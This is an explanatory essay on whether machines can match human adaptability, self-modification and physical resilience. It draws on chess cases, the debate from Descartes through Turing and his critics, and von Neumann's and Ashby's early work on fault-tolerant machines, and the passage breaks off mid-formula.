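# Whether machines can be adaptable, self-modifying and physically resilient in the way people are

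## What counts as a skill outside the task

People bring adaptability, self-modification and physical resilience to almost everything they do. They cope when the rules change, give up methods that have stopped working, and carry on after an injury or a power cut. Machines have overtaken people at one task after another, including chess and Go, often without gaining any of these abilities. Philosophers and engineers have argued since the seventeenth century about what that gap means. Some hold that machines lack such abilities in principle, while others treat each gap, including the physical ones, as an engineering problem that enough work will solve.

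Chess is a convenient test case because programs play it far better than any human and the ways tournaments go wrong are well documented. A strong human player and a strong program could each face three surprises in the middle of a game: somebody changes a rule, a fire alarm goes off, and the power fails.

### Three surprises at the chessboard

Horde, a variant played on the website Lichess, changes the rules of chess drastically. White has 36 pawns and no king, so Black cannot win by checkmate and must capture every white piece instead. A human player can begin after a sentence or two of explanation, though probably badly. Stockfish, the strongest chess program of 2025, cannot play Horde because it works towards checkmate. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, 2025) had to use Fairy-Stockfish, a related program with the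 rules of chess variants built in, as the opponent in Horde games.

The study's main subject was a neural network (roughly, a very large adjustable formula) that had learned from more than 500 million positions of ordinary chess, each paired with the move Stockfish preferred. At Horde it made legal moves about 96% of the time, even though its training had included nothing like those positions. In tournaments against five weakened levels of Stockfish, it came third of six at ordinary chess, fifth at Chess960, in which the back-row pieces start in shuffled order, and last at Horde, where it still won 107 of its 500 games. Following the rules in an unfamiliar position and finding a good plan there were separate abilities, and the network was much better at following the rules.

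Comparing the network with a human is harder than it looks. The network's only input was a description of the current board, so nobody could tell it that the goal had changed, whereas a human would have heard the new rule. People also play worse when a game changes. Against Stockfish, the network did worse at Chess960 than at ordinary chess, but its rating against the humans and bots on Lichess was nearly the same in both games. Mészáros and colleagues suspect that human players rely on memorised openings and familiar patterns, so the shuffled starting position hurts them too, while Stockfish searches for the best move in the same way in both games.

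Here the program lacks *adaptability*, the ability to become competent in a changed or new situation with little experience of it and no outside reprogramming. Fairy-Stockfish plays Horde well, but programmers had prepared it for chess variants, so its play is not evidence of adaptability.

Suppose the human loses several Horde games, works out which habits from ordinary chess are to blame, and writes a page of notes before the next round. That is a mild form of *self-modification*, in which a system changes its own notes, code, weights or body in ways that alter its later behaviour. (Weights are the numbers in a neural network that determine what it does.) To do the same, a program would need a record of its failures, access to the part of itself that caused them, and a way to check that the change had helped. A system can have either self-modification or adaptability without the other,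 since a player may adjust within a single game and keep nothing afterwards, and a program may rewrite itself and get worse.

Responding to the fire alarm takes abilities that have nothing to do with chess. A person hears it, knows what it means, ranks staying alive above winning, and walks out. Such interruptions do happen. Colodro (2025) reported in *Chennai GMs* that a fire on the ninth floor of the tournament hotel forced an evacuation and delayed the first round of a grandmaster event by a day. To respond as a person does, a chess program would need a sensor to detect the alarm, some knowledge of what an alarm implies, a goal that can override the game, and a body or a helper to get the computer out.

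The ability to walk out of a burning hall may be the wrong standard for software, because programs are easy to copy. When Garry Kasparov played the program Deep Junior in New York in 2003, the match rules entitled him to a working copy of a recent version. A fire in the hall could have destroyed the computer running Deep Junior while a nearly identical program survived on Kasparov's computer.

Power cuts have disrupted both human and machine chess players. *Chess speaks for itself* (The Spectator, 2022) recounts that the lights went out during Bobby Fischer's 1971 match against Tigran Petrosian in Buenos Aires. Fischer stayed at the board, and when Petrosian objected, Fischer agreed to let his own clock run while he thought in the dark. Deep Thought, then the world's strongest chess machine, scored four points out of five in a 1994 computer championship. In *Chess*, Hartston (1994) advised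 future opponents of its successor to "go for its plug", noting that Deep Thought's only loss was a forfeit after its power source failed.

*Resilience* is the ability to keep working, perhaps less well, after physical damage or the loss of a resource. Fischer could no longer see the board properly but could still calculate, which is a case of *graceful degradation*, where performance falls gradually as parts fail. Engineers often achieve it through *redundancy*, having more parts than the job needs so that some can fail without stopping it. A battery and a second computer would have kept Deep Thought in the game. Losing a resource can stop people too. In an online team event in 2020, two leading Indian players could still think but had no way to send a move after a power failure cut their internet connection, and they lost on time, according to DT Next's *Power cut forces two Indian chess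 masters lose against Mongolia*.

Three more terms describe the gap between playing chess and everything else in these examples. *Narrow task performance* is how well a system does one specified task under the conditions it was built or trained for. *General capability* is the ability to do many different tasks, including ones the system was not prepared for. A *collateral skill* is one that the task does not require but that a person doing it would have, such as leaving the chessboard when the building is on fire. "Collateral skill" is not an established technical term.

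The nearest thing to a theory of skills outside the task comes from the computer scientist Ernest Davis. In *Using human skills taxonomies and tests as measures of artificial intelligence*, he points out that designers of human examinations leave out whatever they can assume in every candidate. Almost no examination covers basic common sense, and none rewards the answer "I don't know". A machine that passes may therefore have none of the untested skills that a human who passes would have. Many of Davis's examples date from the time of GPT-3, a language model of 2020, and are poor evidence about current systems, but his warning against inferring untested skills from a pass still holds. He also notes that lacking a collateral skill may make no difference to a machine's usefulness. Word processors displaced typists even though they could not change a ribbon or give a frank opinion of a letter.

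### The machine's own skill and its maintainers'

A chess computer need not lose a game because of a power cut, since people can restart it. Under the rules for Kasparov's match with Deep Junior, which appear in full in ChessBase's *Man vs Computer* (2003), the arbiter would suspend play until the power returned and then allow the machine's operator up to 20 minutes to reset the computer. After any other breakdown, the machine's team could do whatever it thought necessary to restore the program while the machine's clock ran. Between games, the team could change anything it liked.

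The same rules describe the operator as "a mechanical extension of the computer", yet he could resign for it and accept or refuse a draw, and he could consult colleagues first. In Kasparov's 1997 match with Deep Blue, IBM could even replace hardware or software during a game, according to the copy of the rules in yergin's *A Blast from the past* (2005), a computer-chess forum post.

Organisers of contests between programs openly acknowledged the human role. The International Computer Games Association (ICGA) defined an entry in its *Rules for the 17th World Computer-Chess Championship* (2009) as "a computing system and one or more humans who programmed it". For an earlier event, ICGA's *Computer Olympiad 2000* required operators who could take back moves and restart the program from an earlier position after a technical problem. When a program recovered from a crash and went on to win, its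 success depended on both the program's chess and the operator's repair work.

To separate a machine's own skill from its maintainers' work, one can ask who noticed the fault, who decided what to do about it, and who did it. If a person did any of these while the machine was running, that part of the recovery belongs to the maintainers. Skills that people built in beforehand count as the machine's own. A computer that switches to its battery without help has some resilience, even though an engineer installed the battery, just as a child taught to leave a burning building has that skill even though it came from a teacher. Adaptability also requires that nobody prepared the system for the particular change.

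We should ask the same questions of human players, who are not always self-sufficient. When a one-hour power cut hit a Gibraltar tournament with close to 250 entrants, the organisers fetched portable lamps, and most players could resume within 15 minutes, as Saunders reported in the *Gibraltar Chronicle*. Alireza Firouzja, unable to walk after an ankle injury, missed one round of a 2026 tournament and played the next from a bed. Singh (2026), in *Injured Alireza Firouzja Plays Super Chess Classic Round 5 From Bed*, mentions that the organisers had set up a special room for him. The difference from Deep Thought is large but still one of degree, since these players needed helpers to provide light or a bed but did not need anyone to restart them.

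### How a learning machine works

A *neural network* is a mathematical function made of many simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called *weights*, adds up the results and passes on the sum in slightly altered form. The chess network described above had about 270 million weights.

*Training* sets the network's weights. A training program shows the network a position, compares its output with the move Stockfish chose, and adjusts every weight to make that move slightly more probable. It repeats this over hundreds of millions of positions. *Use* comes afterwards, normally with the weights frozen, so the network can play a thousand games of Horde without improving. *Continual learning* means learning new things during use and keeping them without losing the old, which would remove that limit.

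A *policy* is the rule, usually a trained network, that a robot or agent uses to turn what it senses into actions. It is often written π(a | s), the probability of taking action a in situation s. For the chess network, s is the board and a is a move. The network learned its policy by imitation, from right answers supplied by Stockfish. In *reinforcement learning*, a system learns from rewards, such as a won game, instead of right answers. The system acts, and the training program makes the actions that led to reward more likely. AlphaZero, a chess and Go program from DeepMind, learned this way from millions of games against itself.

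A *language model* is a neural network trained to predict text. If someone types the rules of Horde into its input, its answers may change accordingly. This is *in-context learning*, in which a model adjusts to recent input while its weights stay fixed. The chess network could not take written rules as input. A model loses what it learned in context when the input is removed, unless something stores it.

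Storage is one job of the *harness*, the software around a model that feeds it input, stores its notes and carries out its actions. *Harness Engineering* (2026) adopts the formula that an agent is a model plus a harness. The term "harness engineering" came into circulation only in February 2026. A language model alone completes a text and retains nothing. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) assigns reasoning to the model, and memory, tools and the execution of actions to the harness. In *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), the harness's functions include determining where to store the state of the work, how to recover from failures and when to stop.

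In 2003, a man at a keyboard did much of this for Deep Junior. Today, when a harness restarts a crashed agent without human help, the recovery counts as the machine's own, even if the model had no part in it. An agent that rewrites its harness is also modifying itself, even though its weights don't change.

### Three claims that need different evidence

"Machines can't do that" may mean that no present machine has the skill, that no machine could have it, or that a machine could show the behaviour without "genuinely" having the skill. Alan Turing answered a list of things machines supposedly couldn't do in 1950, and people have confused these three claims ever since.

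We need tests to establish whether any current machine has a given skill, and the answer applies only to the machines of that time. One well-documented success refutes the claim that machines lack the skill, while failures support that claim only if the test was fair and the machines were the best available. In the Horde result, for instance, one network of modest size adapted poorly when nobody could tell it the new goal, which is far from enough to show that no machine of 2025 could adapt. Other tests address the question more directly, such as the ARC puzzles, which test learning in unfamiliar tasks.

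The claim that no machine could have the skill requires an argument that all possible machines share some feature that rules it out. Failed programs add little to such an argument, because the next one may succeed. A single success would refute the claim, provided that the success was due to the machine and not its operator.

The remaining claim, about genuineness, combines two worries. The first is that the machine has found a shortcut. Davis describes a collection of sentence pairs in which programs had to say whether sentence B followed from sentence A, contradicted it or did neither. The programs scored well, but researchers then found that one could often get the answer from B alone, because the people hired to write the contradictions had often just added a negation. In a parallel case from chess, *Generalization or Memorization?* (2026) reports that KinGPT, a small language model that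 can do nothing except chess puzzles, beat recent open chess-trained language models on a large sample of beginner puzzles. A puzzle score therefore cannot establish understanding, though the beaten models may still have it. Evidence can settle this worry. Researchers can change the task until the shortcut stops working and see whether the machine still performs well, or they can look inside the network.

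The other worry would remain even if the performance survived every such change, because someone may hold that a machine which adapts to anything still does not understand what it is doing, or is not conscious of it. Time's *Can Machines Think?*, written after Kasparov's match with Deep Blue, predicted that people would keep disputing whether computers think even if computers passed Turing's test. Further chess results cannot settle the question, which depends on what one means by "genuine" and on arguments about minds.

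This doubt applies far more to adaptability than to resilience. The claim that a program only appears to understand a new rule at least makes sense, but it is hard to see what it would mean for a computer only to appear to keep running through a power cut, unless someone had secretly restored its power.

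## 1637 to 1976: the argument that machines lack flexible skill, and the first replies

In 1637 René Descartes argued in part five of his *Discourse on the Method* that no machine could cope with as many situations as a person can, and that its failures would show that it lacked understanding. Alan Turing answered a closely related argument in 1950, and philosophers were still disputing his answer in 1976.

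### Descartes's universal instrument

Descartes could imagine a machine that talks, perhaps asking what you want when you touch it in one place and crying out in pain when you touch it in another. But he thought it could never put words together in new ways to suit whatever people said to it, as even a very stupid person can. Similarly, he thought a machine might do some things as well as people or better, but was bound to fail at others. In *Plastic Machines*, a 2010 philosophy paper that quotes the passage at length, Wheeler interprets the remarks about language as one case of a general claim about behaviour.

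The argument has three premises:

1. Human reason is a "universal instrument" that people can use in every kind of situation.
2. A machine acts only through the arrangement of its parts, which Descartes called organs, and it needs a particular arrangement for each particular action.
3. Life presents so many situations that no real machine could hold enough arrangements to cover them.

Descartes's premises about machines imply that no machine can act in all the circumstances of life as reason lets people act. His premise about reason adds the contrast with human beings that he needs to conclude that people are more than machines.

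Descartes called flexible skill in machines impossible "for all practical purposes", a weaker claim than calling it a contradiction. Wheeler describes this as an empirical bet about how many special mechanisms one physical machine could hold. He also warns against picturing Descartes's machine as a fixed list of responses, since Descartes allowed machines some simple learning and memory. On Wheeler's reading, each mechanism produces suitable actions only within a restricted range of tasks. A chess machine of this kind could have one mechanism for fire alarms and another for power cuts, but it would need a further mechanism for any event outside their range.

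The eighteenth-century French materialist La Mettrie gave an early reply. Gunderson (1964) recounts in *Descartes, La Mettrie, Language, And Machines* that La Mettrie pointed to the inventor Vaucanson, who had made a mechanical flute player and a mechanical duck, and suggested that "another Prometheus" might one day make a mechanical man that could talk. Taken alone, the comparison does little to weaken Descartes's argument, because he had already granted that machines could do particular things well.

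The programmable computer is a much bigger problem for him, because it puts the second premise in doubt. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, explained that a digital computer keeps its instructions in its store, coded as numbers, just as it keeps its data. It can therefore be given a new task by changing what is in the store, without rearranging its parts. Turing called such computers universal because, with enough storage and speed, they can imitate any machine that moves in jumps from one definite state to another. The computer does this by working through a table of which state follows from each state and input. A single arrangement of parts can therefore perform any number of actions.

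A defender of Descartes could reply that every action needs special instructions instead of a special organ, since Turing noted that people must program the computer afresh for each machine they want it to mimic. This is sometimes true, as when programmers prepared Fairy-Stockfish for chess variants. But instructions can also be general. A short procedure for addition gives the right answer for 34,957 plus 70,764, and for any other pair of numbers that fits in the computer's memory, although nobody programmed it for that particular sum. The second premise is therefore false as Descartes stated it. It remains open whether equally general procedures exist for the rest of life, and addition is an unusually easy case because one rule covers every instance.

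### Turing's diagnosis

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, archival evidence indicates that Turing knew of Descartes's language test when he wrote his paper. In Turing's own test, the *imitation game*, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of being right after five minutes.

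He then answered nine objections. Under the heading "Arguments from Various Disabilities" he collected claims that machines might do everything so far mentioned but would never do X. The many suggestions for X included being kind, telling right from wrong, learning from experience and enjoying strawberries and cream.

Turing complained that people usually offered no support for these claims. He suspected that they were generalising from the machines they had seen, which were ugly, designed for very limited purposes, and useless for even slightly different ones. He compared these people to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

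This is a plausible account of why many people believed machines were inflexible, but a belief can have a poor origin and still be true. The account also doesn't fit everyone. Gonçalves (2024), in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, points out that a standard dictionary definition of the time contrasted a machine with a being that has life, consciousness and will, and that one of Turing's first critics quoted it against him. For such a critic, a thinking machine was close to a contradiction in terms, so seeing more machines would not have changed his mind. Descartes also gave a reason why machines must be limited, rather than merely generalising from clocks and fountains, and that reason needs a separate answer.

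### Diversity of behaviour and storage

The item on Turing's list closest to Descartes's argument is that a machine cannot have "as much diversity of behaviour as a man". Turing replied that this was just a way of saying that a machine cannot have much storage capacity, and added that until recently a store of even a thousand digits had been very rare.

Turing defined a machine's storage capacity as C = log₂ N, where N is the number of states it can be in. A wheel that clicks round between three positions has a capacity of about 1.6. The Manchester computer, on which Turing worked, had a capacity of about 165,000, or roughly 10^50,000 possible states. Such a machine's next action depends only on its present state and its input, so it has at most N different responses to any given input, and a machine with very little storage cannot behave in many ways.

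However, a machine with a lot of storage need not behave in many useful ways. The Manchester computer would have no skill if someone filled its store with random digits, even though it would be in one of an enormous number of possible states. Storage limits how diverse a machine's behaviour can be, and the program determines how much of that diversity is useful.

Turing said as much elsewhere in the paper, calling the problem "mainly one of programming". He guessed that a capacity of 10^9 digits would be enough for the imitation game, about half his figure for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. At his own rate of a thousand digits of program a day, sixty people could write that much in fifty years if they discarded nothing. He wanted a quicker method, so he turned to machines that learn.

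Turing was even franker in a letter of about June 1951 to the computer pioneer Beatrice Worsley, which Gonçalves prints. He thought the difference between brains and machines was "largely a quantitative matter", and that closing it probably took immensely more storage than anyone had, possibly more than anyone ever would have. But he also allowed that people might get the storage and still not find the right program. This answer is better than the one he published because in it he admits that storage is only part of what a machine needs.

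Turing agreed with part of what Descartes had said about the variety of life. He accepted that nobody could write rules of conduct for every eventuality. Drivers can learn to stop at a red light and go at a green one, but a faulty signal may show both. Some people concluded from this that human beings cannot be machines. Turing thought they were confusing rules of conduct, which are instructions a person can consciously follow, with laws of behaviour, which are laws of nature as they apply to a person's body. People may have no complete set of rules of conduct and still obey laws of behaviour in everything they do.

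The same distinction applies to a machine. When both lights come on, its program and state determine what it does, whether or not a programmer thought of the case. Turing had a program on the Manchester computer that used only 1,000 units of storage and answered one sixteen-figure number with another. He defied anyone to learn enough from its answers to predict its response to an untried number, though an unforeseen response is not necessarily a sensible one.

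### The machine as its own subject matter

Another claim on Turing's list was that a machine cannot be the subject of its own thought. Turing replied that when a machine is solving x² − 40x − 11 = 0, people would naturally call the equation its subject matter at that moment. He argued that a machine can be its own subject matter in the same sense. It can help to write its own programs or predict the effects of changes to its structure. It can also observe the results of its behaviour and alter its programs to achieve some purpose more effectively. Turing called these "possibilities of the near future", but most AI systems that change their own code and weights date from 2025 and 2026.

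It seems paradoxical that a machine's rules could change if they already describe how it will react to anything that could happen to it. Turing answered that learning changes only some of the rules, while those that govern the learning stay fixed. He compared this to the Constitution of the United States, presumably because ordinary laws can change under it.

Turing proposed an early form of reinforcement learning in which a teacher sends the machine signals for reward and punishment. The machine's policy changes while the procedure for changing it stays the same. He tried this on what he called a child machine and taught it a few things, but admitted his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

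Turing also saw that rewards and punishments alone would teach too slowly. Roughly speaking, they give the pupil at most one unit of information each. He imagined a child who had to learn the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess. He therefore wanted the teacher to be able to give the machine orders in a symbolic language as well.

Turing expected some changes to a machine to come from its maintainers rather than from its own experience. An experimenter would build a child machine, see how well it learned, alter the design and try again, much as evolution does but with a person's judgement in place of natural selection. But a teacher can also direct the changes that come from experience. In a lecture of about 1951 that Gonçalves quotes, Turing warned that one could arrange a machine's experiences so that it grew into a structure somebody had planned in advance.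 He thought this "almost on a par with having a man inside the machine".

Turing described a possible way for a machine to do what a chess player does when she works out which of her habits are losing games and changes them. This answers the objection that no machine could do so, although he had not shown that the method would work well. He had not answered the objection that a machine could never be aware of itself, and he knew that. He suspected that many people who listed things machines could not do were really thinking of consciousness. They were unimpressed when told how a machine might do one of these things, because the method seemed "rather base".

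Turing said much less about physical resilience. He thought the imitation game had the advantage of separating physical from intellectual abilities, and he did not want to penalise a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. He also distinguished *errors of functioning*, which come from mechanical or electrical faults, from *errors of conclusion*, such as printing a false equation. He remarked that philosophers like to ignore faults and discuss abstract machines, which by definition cannot have any. An abstract machine also never loses power, so the debate that followed his paper has little bearing on whether a real machine could survive a power cut.

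### The rock box and the vacuum cleaner

Keith Gunderson, who had written about La Mettrie, published a critique of the imitation game in the philosophical journal *Mind* in 1964. Saygin, Cicekli and Akman describe his two main examples in *Turing Test*, their survey of the first fifty years of debate.

In Gunderson's toe-stepping game, an interrogator puts a foot through an opening in a wall and judges, from the way someone steps on it, whether that person is a man or a woman. Gunderson then replaced the man with a box that drops a rock whenever an electric eye detects a foot. If the interrogator made as many mistakes as before, Gunderson would conclude that a box of rocks can take a person's place in this game. He saw no reason to add that rocks can imitate, because "part of what things do is how they do it".

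His other example is a salesman who advertises a vacuum cleaner, the Swish 600, as "all-purpose" and shows a customer how it sucks up bits of dust. The customer asks whether it also picks up paper, straw or mud. It doesn't, and the salesman cannot see why anyone would expect it to. Gunderson thought Turing was in the salesman's position, because "thinking", like "all-purpose", covers many abilities, and a machine that wins the imitation game has demonstrated only one.

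The rock box example raises a doubt about method, while the vacuum cleaner example raises a doubt about range, and one can accept either and reject the other. The doubt about range closely resembles Ernest Davis's warning about human examinations. It is plainly right about chess, since Deep Thought's strong play was no guide to what it would do in a power failure.

Conversation is harder to dismiss as a single ability. John Stevenson replied in 1976 that a machine that is good at the imitation game must be able to do various things. Gunderson had expected this reply and suggested that one might show that these things together still made up a narrow range. According to Saygin and colleagues, Stevenson doubted that this would be an adequate response.

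Turing's own sample questions support Stevenson. His interrogator asks for a sonnet, the sum of 34,957 and 70,764, and a move in a chess endgame. An interrogator could also explain the rules of Horde, ask for a move, change one of the rules and ask again. A machine that kept giving sensible replies would show adaptability, unless someone had prepared it for those specific changes.

James Moor made a similar argument in 1976. As Saygin and colleagues report, he argued that the game lets an interrogator test, directly or indirectly, virtually every activity that would count as evidence of thinking. He treated success in the game as inductive evidence of thinking, which later discoveries could outweigh.

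The word "indirectly" matters because typed answers test only whether a machine knows what to do. For example, if an interrogator asks what one should do when a fire alarm goes off during a chess tournament, a machine can give an excellent answer even if it has no microphone to hear the alarm and no way to leave the hall. Stevenson's reply therefore works for abilities that people can exercise in writing, but Gunderson's objection still holds for physical ones.

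How much a test covers also depends on who asks the questions and for how long. A program called PC Therapist fooled half the judges in a 1991 competition, and Eugene Goostman fooled a third of them in 2014. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that both trials were very small and gave little basis for predicting how the programs would do against average interrogators. Passing many long conversations with expert questioners would be much better evidence of general capability than passing one short chat.

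Richard Purtill complained in 1971 that the imitation game was "just a battle of wits between the questioner and the programmer". His complaint is strongest against claims that a machine is adaptable, because a programmer who foresees a question can store an answer to it.

### Whether matching behaviour is enough

Gunderson's remaining doubt was about method. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had raised a stronger version in 1949, when he said that a machine would not equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it had felt. Turing replied by imagining an oral examination in which the examiner asks the sonnet-writing machine why it chose "a summer's day" and whether "a winter's day" would do as well. The machine answers that the line would scan but that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. Examiners use such questions to find out whether a student has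 understood something or merely learnt it by heart, and Turing saw no reason to demand more from a machine. He thought that anyone who did would be unable to say that other people think.

Ned Block later proposed a theoretical counterexample. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his "Blockhead", a creature that looks human but is controlled by a gigantic table with a stored response for every possible input at every stage of its life. It would behave just as a person does, yet Block said it had the intelligence of a toaster. If Blockhead is conceivable, behaviour alone does not logically guarantee intelligence, although some philosophers would credit it with a little intelligence.

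Nobody could build Blockhead. Drew McDermott calculated that a table for just 50 conversational exchanges would need about 10^22,278 entries, far more than would fit in the observable universe. A machine that held such a conversation would have to use some other method. The figure also supports Descartes's point that a machine with a separate arrangement for every contingency is impossible in practice. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, ruling out Blockhead does not rule out every other way of producing behaviour without intelligence.

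John Searle's Chinese Room, from 1980, avoids the problem of size by assuming a rule book that works. An English speaker in a locked room uses the book to match one string of Chinese characters with another. People outside find her answers to their questions sensible, yet she understands no Chinese. Searle concluded that running the right program is not enough for understanding. Philosophers still dispute this, but even if he is right, it would not show that machines are inflexible, because the example assumes that the room answers as well as a native speaker, presumably including questions about a new game.

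Gunderson was right that how a machine does something can matter, and adaptability shows why. Suppose two programs hear the rules of Horde and play the same good moves, but programmers had secretly prepared the first for Horde, while the second worked out its moves from the explanation. Only the second has adapted. To tell them apart, an investigator would look at how people prepared each program and then try further rule changes. To test for self-modification, the investigator would also need to see what had changed inside the machine and whether it affected later behaviour, but neither test requires a theory of consciousness.

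Moor's view allows such checks. He accepted that facts about a machine's inner workings might overturn a conclusion drawn from its behaviour, but he denied that one needs those facts to draw one. Neither evidence from behaviour nor evidence from inner workings would satisfy someone who holds that genuine skill requires consciousness.

### Keeping behaviour relevant

Wheeler thinks Turing dismissed the objection about diversity too quickly. In his view, people are remarkable less for how many things they can do than for their ability to keep doing relevant things as the situation changes. A chess player who hears a fire alarm, for example, stops caring about the game. A machine could store the rule "leave when the alarm sounds" along with a million others, but it would still have to select that rule at the right moment and ignore the rest. More storage would let the machine hold more rules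 but wouldn't help it choose among them.

Wheeler then sets out a dilemma for engineers. If they build a machine from special-purpose mechanisms, they will need too many of them, which is Descartes's problem. If they build a general reasoner that can draw on everything it knows, they face the *frame problem*, roughly the difficulty of finding what is relevant without checking everything else.

He believes that special-purpose mechanisms can solve part of the problem. In 1998 Anil Seth simulated a wheeled robot in a simple world of power sources and traps. The robot had no internal list of behaviours and no component that chose between them. Separate links ran from its sensors to its wheels, and the wheels followed roughly the sum of the links' outputs. Artificial evolution had shaped the links. The robot gave priority to its most pressing needs and took opportunities as they arose. It didn't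 have to search for what was relevant, because its links already suited the only kind of situation it met. But nothing in this design explains how the robot would switch to the right behaviour in a different kind of situation.

Wheeler calls any machine that could handle such switching a *plastic machine*. He looks for clues in Walter Freeman's research on smell in rabbits, which suggests that patterns of brain activity collapse and form again with each sniff. Such a system is flexible, but Wheeler admits that this flexibility does not ensure that the new behaviour will suit the new situation.

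Wheeler offers evidence that two kinds of design would have great trouble producing flexible behavior, but he leaves other designs open and says explicitly that he is not claiming a flexible machine is impossible. He also remarks that if human beings are machines, then we are plastic machines, in which case such machines already exist. An argument for impossibility would also need the premise that human reason is not a physical process. Descartes believed that, but counting mechanisms does not prove it. *The Abilities of Machines*, a 1981 dissertation from the University of Rochester, examined arguments by Gunderson and others that machines cannot think, act intelligently or behave purposefully, and concluded that all of them failed, though their failure does not show that any machine has these abilities.

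The Cartesian view still has defenders. Carchidi, in *Rescuing Mind from the Machines*, agrees with Descartes that the creative use of language distinguishes human minds from computers. Wheeler wrote that machine intelligence had not yet passed the Turing test, but that statement describes the machines of 2010.

His dilemma may also not apply well to later machines. Wheeler counts systems with general learning algorithms as general reasoners, but his case against general reasoners is mainly about searching through stored rules and facts. In a trained neural network, the input passes through layers of weights, and whatever training has made relevant usually affects the output without an item-by-item search. This may avoid the endless checking that worried Wheeler, but it does not guarantee good judgement in a new situation, as the chess network's poor results at Horde showed.

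## 1948 to 1956: the first designs for machines that survive faults

The computers of the 1940s broke down often, and one failed part could ruin hours of work. A brain keeps working even though it loses cells throughout life. If every machine had to stop at its first fault, no program could make up for that weakness. The philosophers who argued with Turing mostly discussed machines that never break down.

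In a September 1948 lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, the mathematician John von Neumann explained why computers were so vulnerable to faults. A mistake in a microphone or a radar set usually does little harm because it affects only a small share of the work. In a computer, later steps depend on earlier ones, and he estimated that nearly 30% of the steps could each spoil the entire result. A typical problem might take 10^12 operations, while engineers considered a telephone relay excellent if it failed once in 10^9 operations. A computer built from such relays would make about a thousand errors before it finished the problem.

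Part of the difference is in how machines and nerves represent numbers. A nerve that signals pressure fires faster as the pressure rises, so one missing pulse barely changes the message. A computer represents the same quantity in digits, and an error in the first digit makes the number useless. The nerve's method is less efficient, but it loses accuracy only gradually as errors accumulate.

Von Neumann also noticed that engineers wanted errors in computers to be "as conspicuous, as disastrous, as possible", so that they could stop the machine at once. This was the safe policy because a machine that had begun to malfunction usually got worse, and multiple faults were hard to find. The standard method was to divide the machine into smaller and smaller parts until only the faulty one was left, which worked only if there was a single fault.

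### How much damage people survive

Von Neumann overestimated the human nervous system when he supposed that it corrects all its own malfunctions in a normal lifetime, without significant outside help. In a stroke, for example, a blocked or burst blood vessel kills part of the brain. Many survivors regain some speech or movement over the following months, partly because undamaged areas take over some of the lost functions, but many others have lasting disabilities.

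People can sometimes manage without a large part of the brain. Surgeons occasionally remove or disconnect a whole cerebral hemisphere in children with severe epilepsy, and many of these children can still walk and talk, though they usually have a weak hand and lose half of their field of view. The location of the damage also matters, because a small injury to the brainstem, which controls breathing, can be fatal.

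The brain is much less tolerant of losing its oxygen supply. Someone whose brain receives no oxygen passes out within seconds and is likely to suffer permanent damage or die within minutes. A computer also stops when it loses electricity, but it usually works again when the power returns, and nobody can restart a person that way. People are therefore far better than early computers at surviving scattered damage, but worse at surviving a complete loss of the oxygen or power they run on.

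### The homeostat

In *Design for a Brain*, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1952) described a machine that could recover from some changes to its own wiring. He called it the *homeostat* and first published an account of it in 1948. It had four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top, and its only task was to keep the four magnets near their central positions.

The position of each magnet controlled an electric current that its unit sent to the other three units, and the currents from those units turned the magnet. Pushing one magnet could therefore move all four, and their movements then affected the first magnet again. Depending on the direction and strength of each connection, the currents either brought the magnets back to the centre or made them swing further and further out.

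Ashby gave each magnet a safe range of about 45 degrees either side of the centre. When a magnet left that range, a relay closed and a rotating switch in its unit moved to its next position, which changed the connections coming into the unit. The switch stayed there for two or three seconds while the new connections took effect. If the magnet was still out of range, the switch moved again, and this repeated until the magnet was back in range. Each switch had 25 positions, so the four switches had 25^4, or 390,625, combinations.

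The rewiring was random only in a limited sense, because Ashby had taken the settings from a published table of random numbers but the switches went through them in a fixed order. The next setting did not depend on the fault, and the machine kept whichever setting happened to work.

In one experiment Ashby used a single unit whose current fed back into itself, and reversed the connection by hand. The magnet ran out of range, the switch moved once, and the new setting brought the magnet back. When he reversed the connection again, three settings failed before the fourth succeeded. He then tried two units and reversed the effect of the first on the second. The switch moved once and reversed the effect of the second on the first, which cancelled out his interference.

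Ashby compared this with an automatic pilot that keeps an aeroplane level. If a mechanic connected the ailerons the wrong way round, an ordinary automatic pilot would respond to a slight roll by making it worse, and would go on doing so until the plane crashed. A homeostat in its place would also begin by making the roll worse, but would then change its connections until it found some that levelled the plane. (It would need to find them before the plane hit the ground.)

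He thought of his most telling test only after he had built the machine. He joined two of the magnets with a light glass fibre so that they had to move together. The system became unstable, and the switches moved until they reached a setting that worked with the fibre in place. When he removed the fibre, the system became unstable again, which showed that the new setting depended on it.

The homeostat recovered on its own. Ashby had supplied the safe ranges and all the possible settings, but no person noticed the problem, chose the new setting or turned the switch. The machine also showed a very small amount of adaptability and self-modification by rewiring itself to cope with a fibre that nobody had prepared it for.

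Ashby believed that the same principle might explain how animals adapt. He cited an experiment in which a surgeon swapped the attachments of two muscles of a monkey's eye. After the wound healed, the monkey's eyes still moved together. In another experiment, on spider monkeys, the surgeon crossed the nerves to the muscles that bend and straighten the arm. The animals were clumsy at first but eventually moved around almost normally. These results closely resemble what happened when the homeostat's connections were reversed, but they show only that a similar process could be at work in the brain. A later essay, *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, objects that Ashby exaggerated how generally systems settle into equilibrium, but grants that he "was on to something".

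### Why stability was not skill

The homeostat had no memory of what had worked before. Adapting to a second situation usually destroyed its adaptation to the first, so it had to start from scratch if the first situation returned. Ashby contrasted this with a child, who does not forget two times two when learning two times three. The homeostat also could not improve gradually, as a puppy does when it learns to walk, because each setting either worked or failed.

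A single setting could sometimes suit two situations. Ashby repeatedly reversed one connection back and forth, and the switches eventually reached a setting that was stable both ways. But he calculated that this method would soon become hopeless. Suppose that each setting has a one in ten chance of suiting any given situation, and that finding one for a single situation takes a second on average. A setting that suits N situations at once then has a chance of one in 10^N, and finding it takes an average of

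t = 10^(N−1) seconds.

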